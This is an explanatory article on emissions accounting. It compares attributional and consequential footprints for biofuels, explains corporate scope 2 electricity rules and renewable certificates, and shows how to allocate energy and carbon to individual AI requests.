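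Other sectors don't stay the same either. Farming and forestry change the most, and the second simplification leaves out the 104 grams from land-use change. It also leaves out some changes that lower emissions. In the model that Searchinger and colleagues used, higher prices reduce world meat consumption by 0.9 percent and dairy consumption by 0.6 percent, and about half of this reflects poorer diets in developing countries. A consequential footprint counts those reductions in ethanol's favor, so it can estimate emissions accurately and still be a poor guide to whether the policy is good.

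Emission intensities may rise or fall. Farmers who grow more corn may use poorer land or rotate their crops less, which raises emissions per tonne. The gasoline that ethanol displaces may also differ from the average. In 2007, when US fuel rules were taking shape, some people expected fuels from tar sands and coal to become much more common, according to the National Academies' *Current Methods for Life-Cycle Analyses of Low-Carbon Transportation Fuels* (2022). If ethanol displaced a tar-sands fuel at, say, 110 grams per MJ, the supply-chain saving would be 36 grams per MJ instead of 18.

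The equation also shows why a fuel's effect on the climate depends on the policy. A subsidy for ethanol makes fuel cheaper and may increase driving, while a gasoline tax that leads to the same amount of ethanol makes driving more expensive. Fuel use therefore changes differently under the two policies, even though the two footprints are the same.

### Replies and a concession

The article drew several replies in 2014. According to Brander and colleagues, one of them, *The Use of Life Cycle Assessment* by Brandao, Clift and colleagues (2014), defended using attributional figures for product labels and for checking whether companies comply with regulations. Attributional figures have a real advantage for such checks, because a regulator can audit a refinery's gas bills but not a forest that would have stayed standing without ethanol.

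Finnveden and colleagues later raised the more basic objection that much of the case against attributional assessment assumes that consequences are the only proper basis for a decision. Someone might just want to buy the product with the lowest environmental impacts. They also point out that people use life-cycle assessments to learn, for example, which stage of a product's life causes the most emissions. These are good reasons to keep attributional assessments, but they don't help much with an ethanol mandate. A government that justifies the mandate by saying it will reduce emissions needs to know whether emissions will fall.

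Dale and Kim (2014), in *Can the Predictions of Consequential Life Cycle Assessment Be Tested*, doubted that economic models can predict how systems will change. They had already tried to test predictions of indirect land-use change against historical data. O'Hare, Delucchi and colleagues, including Plevin (2011), disputed that test's statistics and its definition of the problem in *Comment on "Indirect land use change for biofuels"*.

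Such tests are difficult because they need a baseline, the amount of cropland there would have been without biofuels. Suppose a country's cropland would shrink from 10 million hectares to 8 million without biofuels, but shrinks only to 9 million with them. Recorded cropland falls by a million hectares, even though biofuels have kept a million hectares under cultivation that would otherwise have returned to grass or forest. A simple comparison of biofuel production with cropland could miss this effect. Martin describes a better test in recent work by Chen, Sexton and Smith, which relies more on data and less on model structure than GTAP does. They find that growth in vegetable-oil diesel from 2002 to 2018 led to enough deforestation in Indonesia and Malaysia to outweigh any climate benefit.

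Hertwich (2014) also commented on the article in *Understanding the Climate Mitigation Benefits of Product Systems*. Sangwon Suh and Yi Yang replied in another journal with *On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA*. Like Dale and Kim, they questioned whether models of whole markets can predict real changes accurately. They argued that an analyst may ask the right question and still get a worse answer than someone using averages. Gagnon and Cole's comparison of electricity factors suggests this can happen.

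In *Response to “On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA”*, Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2014) called this a straw man because they had never claimed such abilities for consequential assessment. Their original article had already conceded that projections depend on scenarios, and that different ways of analyzing a complex policy can give "divergent outcomes that can be equally plausible".

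They argue that this uncertainty is useful to a policymaker, who should prefer options that have good results in every plausible scenario. The table below applies this test to ethanol, using GREET's figures and a range of values for the other two unknowns. It assumes that ethanol from waste has the same footprint that GREET gives for ethanol from plant biomass, 27 grams per MJ, and that using the waste causes no land clearing.

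| Change in emissions per MJ of biofuel | Displaces 1 MJ of gasoline | Displaces 0.9 MJ | Displaces 0.8 MJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn ethanol, land-use change of 10 g | −8 g | +1 g | +10 g |
| Corn ethanol, land-use change of 20 g | +2 g | +11 g | +20 g |
| Corn ethanol, land-use change of 104 g | +86 g | +95 g | +104 g |
| Ethanol from waste | −65 g | −56 g | −47 g |

Corn ethanol reduces emissions in only one of the nine cases, while ethanol from waste reduces them in all three. Waste ethanol is therefore the safer choice, even without knowing the exact land-use figure. But a cleaner refinery would improve the results for corn, and waste is only safe if nobody was already using it. Martin points out that soap makers and livestock farmers already use tallow and used cooking oil, so taking those fats for fuel has indirect effects too, much like burning the Scottish distillers' grain.

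Plevin and co-authors accepted some uses of attributional assessment, such as allocating responsibility for harm. This is close to Brander's two-step approach for companies.

### Rules that mix the two methods

Fuel regulators mostly did not choose between the methods. The National Academies reviewed four programs, and none includes biofuels' effect on fuel markets in its figures.

| Program | Use of the fuel's emissions figure | Treatment of indirect land-use change |
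|---|---|---|
| US Renewable Fuel Standard | Decides whether a fuel qualifies | In the figure |
| California Low-Carbon Fuel Standard | Sets the number of credits or deficits | In the figure |
| EU Renewable Energy Directive (2018) | Decides whether a fuel qualifies | Limits on some crop fuels, outside the figure |
| Brazil's RenovaBio | Sets the number of credits | Not in the figure |

Under the US standard, a fuel must emit at least 20, 50 or 60 percent less than petroleum fuel, depending on its category. To estimate these emissions, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combined consequential modeling of farming and land use with mostly attributional figures for production. The exact result matters little once a fuel has passed its threshold. The threshold itself mattered less for corn ethanol because Congress exempted plants that already existed or were under construction. The EPA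 calculated in 2010 that the exemption could cover 14.8 billion gallons of annual capacity, compared with a cap of 15 billion gallons on corn ethanol.

In California, a fuel earns credits in proportion to how far its score is below a benchmark. The supply-chain part of the score is mainly attributional, and the state adds a land-use value from GTAP. Martin lists these values as 71.4 grams per MJ for palm oil, 29.1 for soybean oil, 14.5 for canola oil, and zero for used cooking oil and animal fats. As of November 2025, the state had not updated its land-use analysis in a decade.

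The EU uses attributional figures for its savings thresholds, which ranged from 50 to 70 percent in the 2018 directive, depending on a plant's age. It deals with land separately, capping food-based biofuels at 7 percent or less of transport energy and excluding crops from certain recently converted land. The directive lists land-use estimates (12 grams for cereals, 13 for sugar crops and 55 for oil crops), but they don't count toward the thresholds. Even the EU's supply-chain figures are not purely attributional. According to Brandão (2021), its original method allocated emissions to most by-products by energy content, assigning 38.7 percent of the emissions up to oil extraction to the rapeseed cake, but it credited surplus electricity for the power it displaced.

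California's scores contain a similar mixture. If a refinery sells electricity, it gets a credit based on the average regional grid. On the small grid in the previous section, the credit would be 117 grams per kilowatt-hour, although each kilowatt-hour sold around the clock would reduce emissions by 433 grams in the short run. Biogas from manure gets a credit for methane that would otherwise have escaped from an open lagoon. This credit depends entirely on that baseline, so there would be no reason to award it if the law already required farms to capture the methane.

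The National Academies committee calls mixed scores methodologically inconsistent because they measure neither the average emissions of a fuel nor the effect of using more of it. Martin, who served on the committee, says a mixed score "does not answer any well-defined question".

The mixture still has some merit. In Plevin's equation, land-use change is probably the largest term that the supply-chain comparison leaves out for crop-based fuels. Adding even a rough value for it should usually bring the result closer to the real change in emissions. A mixed score can therefore be seen as an unfinished consequential estimate that uses averages where nobody has calculated anything better. But a regulator can't tell from the score how much is still missing. For example, including the rebound in fuel use would raise the score of most biofuels, while a different assumption about displaced oil could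 lower it.

Another problem is that separate values for each fuel may not add up to their combined effect. The EPA calculated each value by increasing one biofuel at a time in its models. *Indirect land use change and biofuels* (Kim, Dale and colleagues, 2014) calls this method fundamentally flawed. For example, suppose more ethanol alone leads farmers to clear 10 million hectares, and more biodiesel alone leads them to clear 5 million. If both increase together and compete for the same good land, farmers might clear 18 million hectares, 3 million more than the sum of the separate figures. For corn ethanol alone, the effect of scale seems modest. When Searchinger and colleagues reduced the increase in ethanol from 56 to 30.6 billion liters, land-use emissions per MJ fell by only 10 percent.

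Some critics want regulators to leave indirect land-use change out altogether, and *On the Inclusion of Indirect Land Use in Biofuel Regulations* gives several reasons for doing so. A common complaint is that counting it punishes companies for what farmers do in other countries. Legal Planet's *Indirect Land Use Change and Biofuels* (2010) replies that the companies only lose a special benefit meant to reward socially useful production, and that there is no reason to keep paying for production that isn't useful. This argument works for a subsidy but is less convincing for California's credits, where companies compete and an error in one land-use value can move business from one crop to another.

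### Canola oil and palm oil

Such an error can matter a lot for diesel made from vegetable oil. In the California program, a producer that switches from palm to canola oil improves its score by 71.4 − 14.5 = 56.9 grams per MJ from land-use change alone. But food companies also use canola oil, and they may switch to palm oil if fuel producers buy the canola. Chen, Sexton and Smith find that the amount of deforestation depends little on which vegetable oil goes into fuel, because the oils are close substitutes. If they are right, most of the 56.9-gram improvement doesn't reduce actual emissions. Brander's food company had the same problem with farmed fish.

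An average supply-chain figure would not have revealed this, and the consequential part of the score may have made it worse. The state used a consequential model but treated its results as a fixed property of each oil, as if a buyer's choice of oil also determined how much deforestation occurred.

The National Academies committee could not agree on a remedy. Some members wanted attributional scores for individual fuels, along with separate limits to prevent wider harm. They reasoned that producers can control their own refineries and choose cleaner suppliers. Others wanted consequential scores, because attributional ones may favor a fuel that raises total emissions. All members agreed that a government should use a consequential assessment of the whole policy to check that it is likely to reduce emissions, and should probably repeat the check from time to time.

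Martin now favors the first of these arrangements, after defending land-use values in fuel scores for most of 18 years. Attributional scores would reward producers for cutting emissions in their own supply chains, and the government would directly limit how much vegetable oil and other crops can go into fuel. Consequential modeling would still help set the limit. The government would no longer have to estimate precisely how much worse palm oil is than canola oil. But it would have to decide how much of each crop the food market can spare, and farmers and fuel companies would surely dispute that too.

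Martin reports that vegetable oil and biofuel producers persuaded policymakers to exclude indirect land-use change from federal tax credits, while the government proposed larger biofuel mandates. Under those credits, diverting soybean oil from food to fuel is now counted as having no land-use footprint.

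## How do companies count the emissions of the electricity they buy?

Companies report their greenhouse gas emissions in three scopes defined by the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Scope 1 is what a company emits itself, for example from its boilers and trucks. Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity, steam, heat and cooling it buys, and scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its supply chain and the use of its products. Since 2015 the Protocol has required two figures for scope 2. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grid where the company operates, and the market-based figure depends on which electricity the company has chosen to pay for (GHG Protocol, *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, 2026). Both are attributional, so neither estimates how the company's purchases change total emissions.

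### How a certificate works

When a wind farm generates a megawatt-hour, a registry can issue a certificate for it. The owner may sell the certificate with the electricity or separately, and whoever ends up with it may report one megawatt-hour of use at the wind farm's emission rate, which is zero. The electricity mixes with all the other power on the grid. Some companies buy only certificates, while others sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract for a plant's output, which can help a developer borrow the money to build the plant.

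Certificates divide up a grid's emissions correctly only if the certificate holders alone claim the wind power. On the small grid described earlier, plants emit 270 tonnes of CO2 for every 2,300 megawatt-hours, and wind supplies 600 of those. Suppose some customers buy all the wind certificates and report zero. If the other customers apply the grid average of 117 g/kWh to their 1,700 megawatt-hours, they report 200 tonnes, and 70 tonnes go unreported. They should use the residual mix, which is the average for unclaimed electricity. It is 270/1,700, or 159 g/kWh, and with it the footprints add up to 270 tonnes again. So when one customer buys certificates, the other customers' footprints rise, and total emissions may not change.

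### One data center, several footprints

Suppose a company owns the 10-megawatt data center from the earlier example, which runs around the clock and uses 87,600 megawatt-hours a year. Each year the company buys 87,600 certificates from a solar farm that generates 30 megawatts for eight hours a day and nothing in the other sixteen.

Under the present rules, the company can match certificates to its electricity use over the whole year, so its market-based footprint is zero. If it had to match them hour by hour, it could use only 10 of the 30 megawatts while the sun shines. It would have to count the other 58,400 megawatt-hours at the emission rate of the residual mix, for a footprint of 9,300 tonnes.

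The data center adds 38,000 tonnes a year at the short-run margin, as calculated earlier. Suppose gas plants emitting 400 g/kWh generate less when the solar farm produces power. The company's purchase then avoids 35,000 tonnes if the farm exists only because of it, and nothing if someone would have built the farm anyway.

| Figure for one year | CO2 |
|---|---|
| Location-based | 10,300 t |
| Market-based, no certificates | 13,900 t |
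| Market-based, certificates matched over the year | 0 t |
| Market-based, certificates matched by the hour | 9,300 t |
| Estimated change, if the purchase led to the solar farm | +2,900 t |
| Estimated change, if the farm would exist anyway | +38,000 t |

The company can truthfully report zero scope 2 emissions, but it would be wrong to conclude that its data center adds nothing to emissions. The zero also doesn't change the company's scope 1 and scope 3 emissions. *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power* (Holder, 2026) reports that Amazon's emissions rose even though it matched its global energy use with clean power.

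### Do certificates lower emissions?

Matthew Brander, Michael Gillenwater and Francisco Ascui argued in *Creative accounting* (2018) that buying certificates generally does not lead to more renewable power. In the United States, the income from voluntary certificates had been too small and uncertain to decide whether a developer built a wind farm, and subsidies and state mandates mattered far more. A company can therefore buy certificates and cut its market-based footprint without affecting emissions. Brander and his colleagues recommended that companies use the location-based figure and report separately on any actions that do affect emissions.

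In *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022) studied 115 companies with targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks whether company targets are consistent with the Paris Agreement. The companies' combined scope 2 emissions fell by 31 percent from 2015 to 2019 as reported, but by only 10 percent without the reductions claimed through certificates. The reported decline is fast enough for a 1.5°C target, but the decline without certificates is barely fast enough for "well below 2°C". If the trend continued, 42 percent of the companies' promised scope 2 reductions would not be real.

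That calculation gives certificates no credit, which is probably too harsh on companies whose contracts got a plant built. But the companies didn't achieve the 10 percent themselves, since grids were getting cleaner without their help.

In *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies*, Xu, Ricks and colleagues (2024) tested stricter rules for buyers by comparing annual matching, hourly matching and emissions matching in a model where investors can build and close power plants. With emissions matching, a company buys clean power on any grid until that power avoids as many emissions as the company's own electricity use causes. The data center above would need 95,000 megawatt-hours of solar power on its own grid, but only 42,000 on a grid where solar power displaces coal plants that emit 900 g/kWh.

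In the model, annual matching and emissions matching had little long-run effect on total emissions, while hourly matching reduced them substantially but cost more. Under the first two rules, buyers sign contracts with the cheapest wind and solar farms, which investors would mostly have built anyway. Under hourly matching, buyers also have to pay for power at night and in calm weather, for example from batteries or geothermal plants, and fewer of those would be built without these buyers. *System-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free electricity procurement in Europe* (Riepin and Brown, 2022) found that matching 90 to 95 percent of a company's use by the hour cost only slightly more than annual matching, but the last few percent could be very expensive with just wind, solar and lithium-ion batteries.

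These results depend on the assumption that investors build every profitable plant. But a developer with a profitable project may still not get a loan without a long contract, in which case even annual matching could lead to new plants. The comparison also holds the number of buyers fixed. If hourly matching avoids three times as much CO2 per megawatt-hour but two thirds of the buyers give up, it achieves no more than annual matching. Much of the dispute over the Protocol's rules is about how many buyers would give up, which the models don't predict.

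### The 2025 proposal

The Protocol began revising its scope 2 rules in November 2022 with a survey that drew over 400 responses. A working group of about 45 experts then drafted changes for the Independent Standards Board. In May 2025 board members unanimously backed hourly matching in a discussion without a formal vote, according to GHG Protocol's *Summary of ISB Meeting* (2026). That July they voted 10 to 1 to consult on the changes to both methods, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Standard Advances* (2025).

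The consultation, which opened on October 20, 2025, proposed that large companies would have to match certificates to their electricity use by the hour and use only certificates from plants that could plausibly deliver power to them. At present, a company in Florida can use certificates from a wind farm in Oregon. Smaller companies could keep annual matching, and a company without hourly meter readings could estimate its hourly use from a standard load profile, which is the typical daily pattern for a place such as an office or a hospital. The board also asked about a legacy clause to protect contracts that companies had already signed.

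The proposal would also change how companies count electricity without a certificate. Where no residual mix is available, they can currently use the grid average, which causes the kind of gap shown above (the missing 70 tonnes). They would instead have to use a factor for fossil fuel plants. On the small grid, the fossil average is 491 g/kWh, so the data center without certificates would report 43,000 tonnes, more than four times its location-based footprint. If everyone without certificates did this, the footprints would add up to far more than the grid emits, because nobody would be counting the nuclear power. The proposal partly addresses this by letting customers claim their share of plants they have to pay for through a standard utility tariff.

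The location-based figure would change too. GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation* ranks emission factors by precision, and companies would have to use the most precise one that is free, public and from a credible source. Location comes before time in the ranking, so an annual factor for the local grid is preferred to an hourly factor for the whole country. With hourly factors, the data center's location-based footprint would fall from 10,300 to 8,500 tonnes, because the data center uses the same amount of power every hour, while most other customers use more in the busy hours, when coal plants run.

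Under the proposal, scope 2 would remain attributional. GHG Protocol consulted separately on estimates of avoided emissions over the same months. Its *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts Public Consultation* (2025) was meant to help a second working group, on "actions and market instruments", write rules for reporting the effects of companies' actions.

### Who wanted what

The scope 2 consultation received nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports how 909 respondents rated hourly matching on a scale from 1 to 5. In the table, ratings of 4 and 5 count as support, and ratings of 1 and 2 count as little or no support.

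| Respondents | Number | Support | Little or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 909 | 22% | 70% |
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Nonprofits and civil society | 71 | 49% | 45% |
| Academia | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |
| Europe | 332 | 30% | 61% |
| North America | 312 | 16% | 78% |
| East Asia | 156 | 15% | 81% |

The difference between companies and software providers is unsurprising, since companies would have to pay for hourly matching and software providers would sell the tools for it. The 70 percent is a poor guide to general opinion, because respondents chose to take part and nearly half were companies. The Protocol had said in advance that the consultation was not a vote.

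Supporters of hourly matching mostly want the market-based figure to follow the physical supply. Among them, 96 percent chose the reason that it better reflects how grids operate and stops companies from claiming solar power at night. Many also expect it to create demand for storage and for clean plants that can run at any hour. In an open letter published in June 2026 by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group (CATF (2026)), the signatories accept that zero scope 2 emissions would become harder to reach and call this a strength. They think the difficulty may also lead companies to try other ways of cutting emissions and to report them separately.

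Among those who gave a low rating, 87 percent thought the requirement could discourage companies from buying clean energy voluntarily, and 86 percent thought it would be too much of an administrative burden. Some pointed to countries in Africa and Asia where utilities don't supply hourly data and registries can't issue hourly certificates. Nine members of the Protocol's working group had already proposed making hourly matching optional, in a paper from EKOenergy (2025). When the consultation asked about exempting smaller users, 76 percent of the 748 who answered were in favor.

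Many opponents also deny that the market-based figure should follow physical supply. ACORE (2026), a US renewable energy association, argues that using electricity and buying clean electricity are separate activities, and that the market-based figure should describe the second because the location-based figure already describes the first. This argument is consistent, and it implies that a company claiming solar power at night is not making an error. But a company that advertises "100% renewable" electricity leads most customers to think that it runs on renewable power.

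RECS, an association for the certificate market, makes a more technical objection. Two companies may both match 50 percent of their use by the hour, one in hours when clean power is scarce and the other in hours when it is plentiful. On the small grid, a new plant that runs only in the busiest hours avoids 900 grams per kilowatt-hour, and one that runs only in the quietest hours avoids nothing. RECS is right that the percentage does not show this difference, but annual matching does not show it either, and it also leaves out the difference between day and night.

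A third group wants companies to get credit for the emissions they avoid. Some of its members would replace the market-based method with consequential accounting, and others would report the two side by side. Batteries are one of their better examples. Suppose a battery on the small grid stores 100 megawatt-hours in quiet hours and returns 85 in busy hours. In the owner's inventory, the 15 megawatt-hours lost add about 1.8 tonnes of emissions at the average factor. But the battery charges with clean power that would have gone unused, and coal plants generate 85 megawatt-hours less when it discharges, which saves 76 tonnes.

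But this group did not get the formula it wanted. The second consultation proposed multiplying megawatt-hours by marginal emission rates. GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) reports that 63 percent of the 133 people who answered the question considered this formula inappropriate. Many said it requires too much data. Others said it left out half of an earlier proposal, which subtracted the emissions avoided by a company's projects from the emissions caused by its electricity use.

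### Choosing the contract or the baseline

The simplest way for a company to lower its market-based figure is to buy the cheapest certificates, perhaps from a hydroelectric dam that has been running for fifty years. That figure falls to zero, but the dam produces the same amount of power as before, and the residual mix gets slightly worse for everyone else. A deliverability rule would exclude dams on distant grids but still allow an old dam nearby. Some respondents therefore wanted a third condition, which the consultation draft did not include, requiring certificates to come from newer plants.

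Hourly matching would also leave companies some room to choose data that make their emissions look lower. A company that uses most of its electricity at night could look better with a standard load profile that assumes daytime use, so the rules would have to specify when a profile is allowed. The location-based figure has a similar weakness, because companies could choose whether to pay for more detailed emission factors and would have the most reason to do so when the detailed factor is lower.

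With avoided emissions, a company can choose the baseline. The solar farm in the example generates 87,600 megawatt-hours a year, and the amount of CO2 it avoids depends on what would have happened without it:

| Assumed world without the solar farm | CO2 avoided per year |
|---|---|
| Someone builds the same farm anyway | 0 t |
| New wind farms supply 60 percent, gas plants the rest | 14,000 t |
| Existing gas plants supply everything | 35,000 t |
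| Existing coal plants supply everything | 79,000 t |

An auditor can check the 87,600 megawatt-hours against a meter, but not the choice of row. The company also has a reason to leave out the 38,000 tonnes that its data center adds. Respondents said that utilities, buyers and owners of storage might all claim the same reduction, and pointed to the inflated claims and disputed baselines in the market for carbon offsets.

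Additionality tests, which check whether a project depended on the company's support, are the usual protection. Of the respondents who rated a regulatory test, which excludes any project the law already demands, 64 percent would require it. About half would require a timing test, under which the company has to sign its contract before the developer makes the final decision to invest. Both tests exclude some of the clearest cases of projects that would have gone ahead anyway. But a developer who has privately decided to build can still pass the timing test by waiting for a corporate buyer to sign before making the decision official.

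The baseline also has to be updated. Suppose the farm displaces coal power for the first five years and gas power after that. If the company fixes the baseline at the start, it will keep claiming 79,000 tonnes a year after the true figure has fallen to 35,000. Recalculating the baseline every year avoids this, and 79 percent of the 103 respondents who answered preferred annual reporting. Some of them objected to recalculation, because a project that helps clean up a grid would then seem to achieve less and less.

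Gaming the baseline seems a more serious problem than gaming contracts. A company that games its contracts can't get its scope 2 footprint below zero, and registries issue certificates only for electricity that plants have generated. Claims of avoided emissions have no such limits, so if companies could subtract them from their inventories, one with a large enough solar portfolio and a generous baseline could report negative emissions while its actual emissions grew.

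### Separate statements

The board reviewed the responses on July 14, 2026. GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) describes two theories of how corporate purchases help the climate. In the "three pillars" theory, strict rules on time, place and new capacity direct money to plants that the grid needs. In the "market expansion" theory, easy rules attract more buyers, whose money speeds up the growth of renewable energy worldwide. The draft, with its strict rules and many exemptions, may not have satisfied either side. In an informal poll, a large majority of the board supported developing two market-based metrics, each with its own requirements and permitted claims. The board has not yet decided whether companies would have to report both.

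This is a considerable change from May 2025, when the same board unanimously supported hourly matching. The decision isn't final. Trellis, a news site on corporate sustainability, reported that the working group would meet again in September to reconcile the comments. As of mid-November 2026, the Protocol's consultation page listed no later decision on scope 2. The Protocol is also merging its corporate standard with ISO's. It plans to consult on a joint draft in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the final version in the fourth quarter of 2028.

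The joint standard will probably keep avoided emissions separate from inventories. In its FAQ, the GHG Protocol (2026) advises companies that want to start early to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their actions separately, "without netting between categories". The company in the example would then report 10,300 tonnes of physical emissions, zero tonnes of market-based emissions, and its estimate of what the solar farm avoided. Brander and colleagues suggested much the same with their gross and net figures. Separate reporting prevents the most harmful use of a generous baseline, since the company can't use the 35,000 tonnes to offset its emissions.

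Separate statements won't stop a company from advertising whichever figure looks best, so it will matter a lot which one regulators and target-setting organizations use. The FRC, Britain's financial reporting regulator, notes that IFRS S2, an international standard for climate disclosure, requires the location-based figure but not the market-based one.

The SBTi also met "strong opposition" when it proposed requiring hourly matching, and it considered recognizing companies that do it instead of requiring it, according to SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Expert Working Group (EWG) Meeting Minutes* (2025). Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that the SBTi's new rules will require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation by the hour. Some companies already have the data.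 Google, for example, tracks its clean energy with hourly certificates, as Stauffer (2026) describes in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*. Under such a disclosure rule, the company with the solar certificates would have to reveal that they match only a third of its electricity use.

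## How much energy and carbon belongs to one AI request?

An AI request is a prompt that a person or program sends to a model, plus the work of answering it. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word. For every token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, but one reading can serve many answers at once. Servers therefore process requests in batches, and most of the energy spent reading parameters would still be used if a batch had one request fewer.

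Other burdens depend even less on a single request. Operators keep spare machines running for busy moments and cool the whole building together. They bought the hardware, and the developer trained the model, before the request arrived. The table shows how much of each burden Google included in a 2025 estimate for one prompt, and what happens to that burden if the user never sends the prompt.

| Burden | In Google's estimate | Effect of dropping one prompt |
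|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 Wh | Falls, usually by less than the average share |
| Ordinary processors and memory beside them | 0.06 Wh | Falls slightly |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 Wh | None, unless the operator later needs fewer machines |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh | Falls roughly in step with the machines' power |
| Making the hardware | About 0.01 g of CO2e | None, though lower demand may reduce later purchases |
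| Training the model | Left out | None, though lower demand may affect the next model |

An average footprint can include a share of every row, while a short-run marginal footprint includes only the parts that would fall right away if the request were not made. For the same prompt, one can therefore be several times larger than the other.

### Google's 0.24 watt-hours

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, reported that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. They metered the machines that serve Gemini, added idle time and building overhead, and divided by the number of prompts. They left out training, users' own devices and the network outside the data center. When they counted only the working chips in the most efficient tenth of data centers, they got 0.10 Wh.

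Google calculates its median of 0.24 Wh per Gemini prompt in an unusual way. Several models answer the prompts, and Google ranks them by their average energy per prompt, then reports the average for the model that answers the middle prompt. Suppose one model answers 60 of every 100 prompts at 0.2 Wh each and another answers the other 40 at 1 Wh each. The median by this method is 0.2 Wh, which would imply 20 Wh for 100 prompts, but they actually use 52 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues prefer the median because a few prompts that use a lot of energy distort the mean. The median is sensible for describing a typical prompt, but multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts doesn't give Gemini's total electricity use.

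Google converted the energy into carbon using a market-based emission factor of 94 g/kWh. Its location-based factor for the same year was 345 g/kWh.

| Emission factor | CO2 from 0.24 Wh |
|---|---|
| Google, market-based (94 g/kWh) | 0.023 g |
| Google, location-based (345 g/kWh) | 0.083 g |
| Short-run marginal, Washington, D.C. area (567 g/kWh) | 0.136 g |

Adding 0.010 g, mostly for making the hardware, gives the published total of 0.03 g. The hardware is about 30 percent of that total, but 11 percent of the total calculated with the location-based factor. The last row is not a consequential footprint, because it multiplies a marginal emission factor by an average amount of energy, and not sending the prompt would save less than 0.24 Wh.

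### From chat answers to agents

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query in June 2025, but did not explain the method. Microsoft researchers later estimated a median of 0.31 Wh. The French developer Mistral published a figure of 1.14 g of CO2e for a 400-token answer, over 30 times Google's figure, but did not say how much energy the answer used. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, points out that the figures from OpenAI, Mistral and Google use different boundaries, workloads and units.

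Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to one boundary, the servers plus building overhead.

| Task | Reference value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 2.5–6.0 Wh |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh |

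The energy figure for a short chat answer is fairly solid, with five independent estimates for ordinary chat systems between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The figure for a coding agent comes from one person's records. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code in mid-2026. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. The best estimate is that this work used 170 kWh in total, or about 150 Wh per prompt.

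About 96 percent of those tokens were earlier text that the agent read again at each step. Rereading takes less energy than reading new text because the earlier computation is stored, but no developer has published how much less. Hausfather assumed that it takes 10 percent as much, because AI companies charge about a tenth as much for it, and tried 1 and 25 percent as limits. The estimate therefore depends partly on allocating energy by price. Energy use also depends on the length of the work. Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, while another programmer, Simon Couch, estimated 41 Wh for a median session.

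Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modeled AI electricity use at an Australian university with 20,000 students. In their model, multiplying a typical energy figure per prompt by the number of prompts staff type gives too low a total, because the heaviest 10 percent of requests use about 60 percent of the electricity and because the count leaves out the extra calls that agents make. The modeled total is about 3.4 times the simple estimate under present use and about 15 times in a scenario of heavy use in 2030.

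These factors depend on an assumed mix of tasks, but the direction of the error is hard to dispute. The present total is still small. The model's estimate for the whole university is 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, less than two average American homes use, with a range from 3.1 to 47.1.

### Dividing one batch

All these averages require a rule for dividing the energy of a shared machine. Lu (2026), in *GreenPassport*, proposes a standard for reporting the carbon of AI requests, including those that a data center in another country answers. The default rule starts with the measured energy of a batch, subtracts what the machine would have used while idle, and divides the rest. Each request's share is

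(p + μd + νm) / (the sum of p + μd + νm over all requests in the batch),

where p is the time spent reading the prompt, d the time spent writing the answer, and m the memory the request takes up. The provider chooses the weights μ and ν and has to declare them. Lu also accepts other rules, including division by output tokens, by marginal energy, or by a Shapley-style average over orders of arrival. They can give different results for the same measurements, so every report has to name its rule.

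A small batch with invented numbers shows how much the rules differ. Requests A and B each need 100 tokens of output, and C needs 400. All three start together, and their prompts are short enough to ignore. At each step, the server spends 3 joules reading the model's parameters and 1 joule on each answer still in progress. The first 100 steps use 6 joules each. C then continues alone for 300 steps at 4 joules each, for a total of 600 + 1,200 = 1,800 joules, or half a watt-hour.

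| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 300 J | 300 J | 1,200 J | 1,800 J |
| Marginal energy | 100 J | 100 J | 1,300 J | 1,500 J |
| Average over orders of arrival | 200 J | 200 J | 1,400 J | 1,800 J |

The token rule assigns 3 joules to each token, or 1,800 joules to 600 tokens. Lu's default rule gives the same result here if memory has no weight, because each token takes one step and all the steps are the same length.

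The marginal rule assigns each request the energy the server would save without it. Without A, the server saves only A's own 100 joules, because it still has to read the parameters for B and C. Removing B also saves 100. Without C, the server can stop after 100 steps, using 500 joules instead of 1,800, so it saves 1,300. These savings add up to 300 joules less than the total, because the server still has to read the parameters during the first 100 steps whichever request is removed.

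For the last row, we add the requests in every possible order. A adds 400 joules if it comes first and 100 if it comes second or third. Each position is equally likely, so A's average is (400 + 100 + 100)/3 = 200 joules. C adds 1,600 joules if it comes first and 1,300 otherwise, an average of 1,400. Splitting the energy of each parameter reading equally among the requests that share it gives the same result. This shortcut is useful because a batch of 50 requests has too many possible orders to list.

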